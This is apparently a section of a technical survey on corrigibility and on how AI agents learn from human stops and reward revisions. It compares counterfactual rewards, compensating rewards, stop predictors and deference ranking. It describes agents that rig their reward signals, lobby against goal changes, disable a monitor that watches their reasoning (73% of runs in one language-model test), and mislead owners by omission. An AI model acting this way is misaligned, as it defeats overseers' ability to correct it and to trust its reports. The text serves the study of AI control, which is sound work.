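The motive is harder to remove when a signal from people determines what the robot should do later. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and a customer's appearance correctly indicates whether they are two times out of three. At the door, the robot loses 1 point each time it asks for ID. Staff also check a random 1% of customers and correct any mistakes they find, and the robot loses 1 point for each. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a customer without one.

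If the robot gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, it is wrong about a third of them, and the staff catch 1% of these mistakes. Half of the customers end up with a wristband and buy a drink, so the average reward per customer is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

If it gives everyone a wristband, the staff catch 1% of the underage half, and everyone else buys a drink:

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

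Checking every ID would prevent all the mistakes, but it would cost 1 per customer and leave the robot with −1/2 on average.

The staff meant the wristband to show the robot whom it may serve, but the robot can earn more by controlling that signal than by using it as intended. A robot that learns its goal from stops has a similar incentive if it can affect when people stop it.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

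Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when a learning process is open to this kind of manipulation. They treat the process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The agent tries to do well by whichever function it ends up with, so the value of a policy is the average, over the histories it might produce, of

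Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the sum runs over the reward functions.

The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen. If no policy can change that average, the process is unriggable. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols,

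P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The history tells the agent which world it is probably in, and the world determines the reward function.

In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if that reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

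An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it makes this swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent will make the swap.

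Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of the career example in a small grid, where every move reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her and came back for the money, earning 9.5. It could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money, but its learning rule used only answers it had heard. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its rule gave each career a probability of one half, so it valued going for the money at 4.9. It earned −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned from either parent.

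The robot in the off-switch game learns in an uninfluenceable way if its human model is right. Whether the route harms the goods is a fact about the world, and the robot cannot expect its estimate of that fact to move in a particular direction. With a worse model, the process becomes riggable. Suppose the robot knows that the owner goes to lunch at noon but still counts every completed trip as one the owner allowed. If it leaves at ten past twelve, nobody will stop it, and its probability that the route is bad will drop from 30% to about 4.5%. It will then value the trip at 8.6, compared with 5.7 for a trip with the owner watching, although the true average for an unwatched trip is 1. To remove the motive to travel unwatched, the designer has to make the likelihood of a stop in the robot's model depend on whether the owner is there, and on anything else the robot could use to affect the signal.

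Even uninfluenceable learning does not remove every motive to avoid a stop. A robot that is nearly sure a route is good expects to lose a delivery when the owner halts it, whatever it learns from the halt. A designer therefore has to consider what the robot learns from a halt separately from the halt itself. The main questions for each of the following designs are whether the robot stops repeating its errors, whether it can still gain by influencing stops, and whether it needs a model of the person.

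### Learning from what people would have signalled

One way to keep an agent from manipulating what it learns is to base the learning on signals from an imagined past, which the agent cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that somebody will put in the envelope in an hour, it can put in one of its own. If it is told to maximize the reward function that somebody would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, putting in its own achieves nothing, because that isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

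The designer chooses a default policy, such as asking the mother. The agent then works out what it would have learned by following that policy in each world it might be in, and weights the answers by each world's probability. It doesn't have to actually follow the policy. In the grid, agents that learned this way went straight to the money when the mother was sure to say "banker", and straight to the stethoscope when she was sure to say "doctor".

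Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same method to the concert. They replace "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID", which is true of exactly the customers who are old enough. These checks are hypothetical, so they don't reduce the robot's reward. With their figures, judging by appearance is now worth about 0.167 per customer. Giving everyone a wristband is worth slightly less, about 0.163, because the extra wristbands risk a penalty and no longer make a customer worth serving.

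In the warehouse example, the default policy could be to take the outdoor route on a dry day while an attentive owner watches. The robot would pursue whatever goal the owner's reaction to that policy would have taught it. A real stop is good evidence of that reaction, so the robot could learn to avoid a harmful route, and it would learn nothing by slipping out at lunchtime. But to infer a reaction that never happened, the robot needs a good model of the owner, and the more the imagined situation differs from real ones, the better that model must be.

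The result also depends on the default policy. In the grid, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct because their default policy was to ask her. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, it received only 2.45, while the counterfactual agent received 5.0. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have been the standard.

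A larger drawback is that people lose some control. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method is no use to people who want their signal to control the agent in the actual world. If the owner has a new reason to object to the route, a robot that aims at what the owner would have signalled last month may correctly conclude that the objection is irrelevant.

The proposed alternative uses real checks that the robot cannot influence. Staff check one customer in a hundred, and only that customer counts towards the robot's reward for serving drinks. The robot usually cannot tell which customer that is, so it does best to treat everyone as if the staff might have checked them. A warehouse owner could similarly inspect a random 1% of deliveries and reward the robot only for those. This method needs no model of the owner, but the robot must be unable to affect or predict the inspections, and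 an emergency stop can't be random.

### Keeping the learning outside the agent

A fair criticism of indifference is that an indifferent robot wastes the information in a stop. The best reply is that engineers can use that information instead, by reading the record of stops and revising the reward function before restarting the robot.

In the warehouse, an engineer who reviews the record once a week would find about six stops on the same route. By then the owner would have missed about 0.7 attempts, causing about 14 units of harm. The harm would be 5 units with the robot that updates its own beliefs, and 200 over the hundred days if nobody changes anything. The engineer can also compare the stops with the weather, open some boxes and ask the owner for a reason. The robot needs no model of the owner for this because the engineer understands the owner well enough.

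The robot might still try to influence the revision. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function at any time. At each replacement, the agent gets a reward that offsets what it gains or loses from the change, similar to the corrective reward in indifference methods.

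Holtman tests the idea on a simulated car factory. At first, the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide that they want fewer petrol cars and upload a new reward function that gives −2 for each one. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. It can earn up to 20 per step before the change but at most 10 afterwards, so it earns more by giving up one petrol car to keep the old function for another step. Without the compensating reward, the agent lobbies, and with enough influence it prevents the change for the whole run of 25 steps. With the compensating reward, it never lobbies, however much influence it has, and it switches to electric cars as soon as the new function arrives.

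Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Holtman's process is riggable too, since the agent could still delay the upload, but the compensating reward removes what the agent would gain from the delay.

The payment does not always remove the agent's entire motive to delay the change. In another version of the factory, people who see petrol cars still coming out after the change assume a fault and break the equipment that makes them. The agent obeys the change, so this never happens. But its payment depends on what it would have earned by ignoring the change, in which case people would have broken the equipment. Delaying the change also delays this hypothetical attack, which can make the payment larger. The agent lobbied for a delay when its influence was moderate, but not when it was low or high.

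The agent also plans as if its current reward function will last forever, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before its reward function changes, it interrupts production to build extra petrol-car equipment that it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on the electric-car equipment because it does not plan to build electric cars. The equipment breaks a few steps after the change, and the factory produces nothing from then on. Penalizing skipped maintenance in the original reward function fixes this, but somebody has to foresee the problem. Being able to correct an agent is less useful if the agent has let the equipment for its next goal break.

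Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets the same behaviour with a simpler method. The agent plans in an imagined world where the current reward function stays in force whatever the terminal receives, then takes the same actions in the real world. An agent that planned for the real terminal could earn 10 per step by making paperclips, or type in a new reward function that pays 10 to the power of 10,000. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the imagined world, typing in the new function earns nothing, so the agent makes paperclips.

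Holtman notes that making an agent indifferent to being stopped removes only its direct motive to prevent or provoke a stop. If the agent could get more paperclips by threatening people until they help, it might still block the stop button to make the threats work better. An indifferent agent also has no reason to make the record of stops informative, or to find out why people are walking towards the terminal. Much therefore depends on how quickly people notice a problem and how well they diagnose it.

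*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a newer way for people to revise an agent's goal from outside. It first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent one by other means. It then scores each action by the reward the agent predicts it would get if it took that action and refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses, and its objective includes no later rewards. Because it gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives, it gains nothing by provoking one.

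The paper tests this on three language models with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit if it detected cheating. They disabled the monitor in 73% of runs when the instructions mentioned that they could. When the instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still tried to cheat in about 92% of runs, so they still needed correction even though they had largely stopped resisting it.

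### Predicting stops without explaining them

A program can also learn which situations lead to stops without learning why. The blocking program that Saunders and colleagues used had only labels showing whether a person had blocked each move. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

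The program does not have to change the agent's goal, and people can move it from one agent to another. In Pong, it blocked every catastrophe by several agents that were not used in its training, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is an advantage over teaching the agent itself, because an agent can forget what it learned.

Suppose the warehouse has such a program, and it blocks any trip with more than a 50% chance of a stop. If it has a rain sensor, it will learn that the owner stops every rainy trip, 90% of dry trips on a bad route and 10% of dry trips on a good one. It will then block the right trips without anyone explaining the difference between rain and breakage. Without the sensor, it will see stops on 95% of trips on the bad route and 55% on the good one, and block both routes. It may also misjudge a new route, because it does not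 know whether the owner minds rough ground or dislikes outdoor trips in general.

How the robot learns determines whether it has a motive to get around the program. An agent that loses reward for each blocked move can gain by finding gaps in the program, as the Road Runner agent did. A designer could omit the penalty and use a learning rule that ignores overrides, as in safe interruptibility. The robot would then gain nothing by avoiding the program, but it would keep attempting the same trips, so the designer could never retire the program.

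People's stops are harder to predict in more open-ended work. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with a web-browsing AI agent. They trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would step in. Users stepped in at about 15% of the steps in the test set. The best trained model was right 85% of the time, no better than always predicting that the user would not step in. On a measure that combines missed interventions and false alarms, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step.

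Even a weak predictor may be useful for deciding when to ask. Guo and colleagues built an agent that asked for help only when the predictor forecast an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 37% higher on average than users had rated an earlier version, but only four of them had tried both.

### Is a stop predictor already a model of the person?

Designers who want to avoid human models might hope that a program that predicts when a person will stop the AI doesn't count as a human model. Saunders and colleagues' program for Pong gives them some support. It takes in an image of the game and learns, in effect, to recognize when the paddle is too close to the bottom of the screen. It does not represent what the researchers believed or wanted. A hand-written rule about the paddle's position could replace it, and nobody would call that rule a model of a person.

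The program predicts what a person would do, and making its predictions more accurate can require knowing more about that person. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants reacted to stalled progress, so a good predictor has to track what the supervisor has been watching, not just the robot's latest action. Guo and colleagues found four styles among their users. For example, some rarely stepped in, while others often did and then handed control back. A predictor trained on one group generally did better on that group than predictors trained on the others, except for a group with only 11 interventions to learn from. Users also stepped in because of unstated preferences, such as for a brand of toothpaste, so an accurate predictor would have to learn those too.

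One useful test of whether a predictor mainly models people or a hazard is whether the correct predictions would change with a different supervisor. In Pong they would hardly change, because the researchers had agreed on a rule about the screen, so that predictor is mostly a model of a hazard. They would change a lot on the web, so the predictor for web users is mostly a model of people. Both are human models in the broad sense that they predict human behaviour, but what the system can do with the prediction matters more.

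Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that can use their knowledge of people to get past inspection. A small classifier that only blocks actions cannot plan anything, but if the robot's planner can consult it, the planner can search for trips the owner is unlikely to stop, including harmful ones the owner tends to overlook. A very accurate classifier would help the planner most, because it would also have learned when the owner's attention lapses. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the classifier separate from the planner, but an agent that learns by trial and error may still find the classifier's gaps.

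### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes waiting for people a goal in its own right. The agent has five values, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, its deference score is 1 if it waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.

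The agent multiplies its score on each of the five values by a weight and adds the results. The weights must be far enough apart that a lower-ranked value cannot outweigh a higher-ranked one. In the warehouse, where a trip is worth between -20 and 20, the designer could give deference a weight of 83, truthfulness 42, low impact 41 and the task 1. Waiting then scores 166 more on deference than acting alone. The most the robot could gain on the other three together is 84 + 41 + 40 = 165, so it waits.

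Nayebi's agent waits for a decision even from an owner who flips a coin, because it gets the reward for deference whatever the owner decides. This reward avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game, where a robot that is certain about what to do has no reason to ask. Nayebi proves that the result holds regardless of how the agent and the human share information or how often the human makes mistakes. A further proof covers many rounds, agents that build other agents, and values learned only approximately, with a limit on the probability of a violation.

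Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the requirements of corrigibility and still do harm on average. To guarantee that it doesn't, he adds Carey and Everitt's conditions that the human is vigilant and that switching the agent off is safe.

The agent also still has some reason to prefer one answer from the human, because its task reward depends on whether the action goes ahead. The truthfulness value penalizes false statements but not omissions. A robot that is rewarded even if the goods arrive broken could truthfully tell the owner that the box will arrive in two minutes, without mentioning the rough ground. The rule against irreversible side effects might not prevent this, because a short message may not change what anyone can do later.

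None of the five values depends on earlier stops. If the task reward counts broken goods as deliveries, the robot can propose the same harmful route every day, and over a hundred days it will do the same 200 units of harm as any other robot that ignores stops. To prevent this, someone would have to revise the task reward, or the robot would have to learn it from stops.

### Combining the designs

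| Design | Does it prevent repeated errors? | Does it leave a motive to influence stops? | Does it need a model of the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual rewards | Yes, if the agent infers the signals correctly | Not to change the lesson, but possibly to avoid the halt | Yes, including how the person would have reacted |
| Revision by engineers | Only after they change the reward function | Mostly not, but indirect motives remain | No |
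| Stop predictor | Yes, in situations it recognises | Yes, if blocked actions cost the agent reward | Yes, but sometimes a very simple one |
| Deference ranked first | No | Yes, through what it chooses to say | No, but the person must be vigilant |

Combining these methods makes some of their weaknesses easier to fix. A predictor could block the harmful route between an engineer's weekly reviews. Deference could help a robot that learns from stops by itself. In the hundred-day example, such a robot did far more harm if it could go without asking once it was confident. If it ranked deference above the task, it would keep waiting however confident it became.

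The robot could still influence what it learns. If it leaves out the rough ground when it describes a trip, the owner is more likely to approve, and a robot that takes every approval at face value will become more confident that the route is good. To correct for this, the robot has to estimate how the owner would have responded to a fuller description. That takes a more detailed model of the owner than the robot needs to wait.
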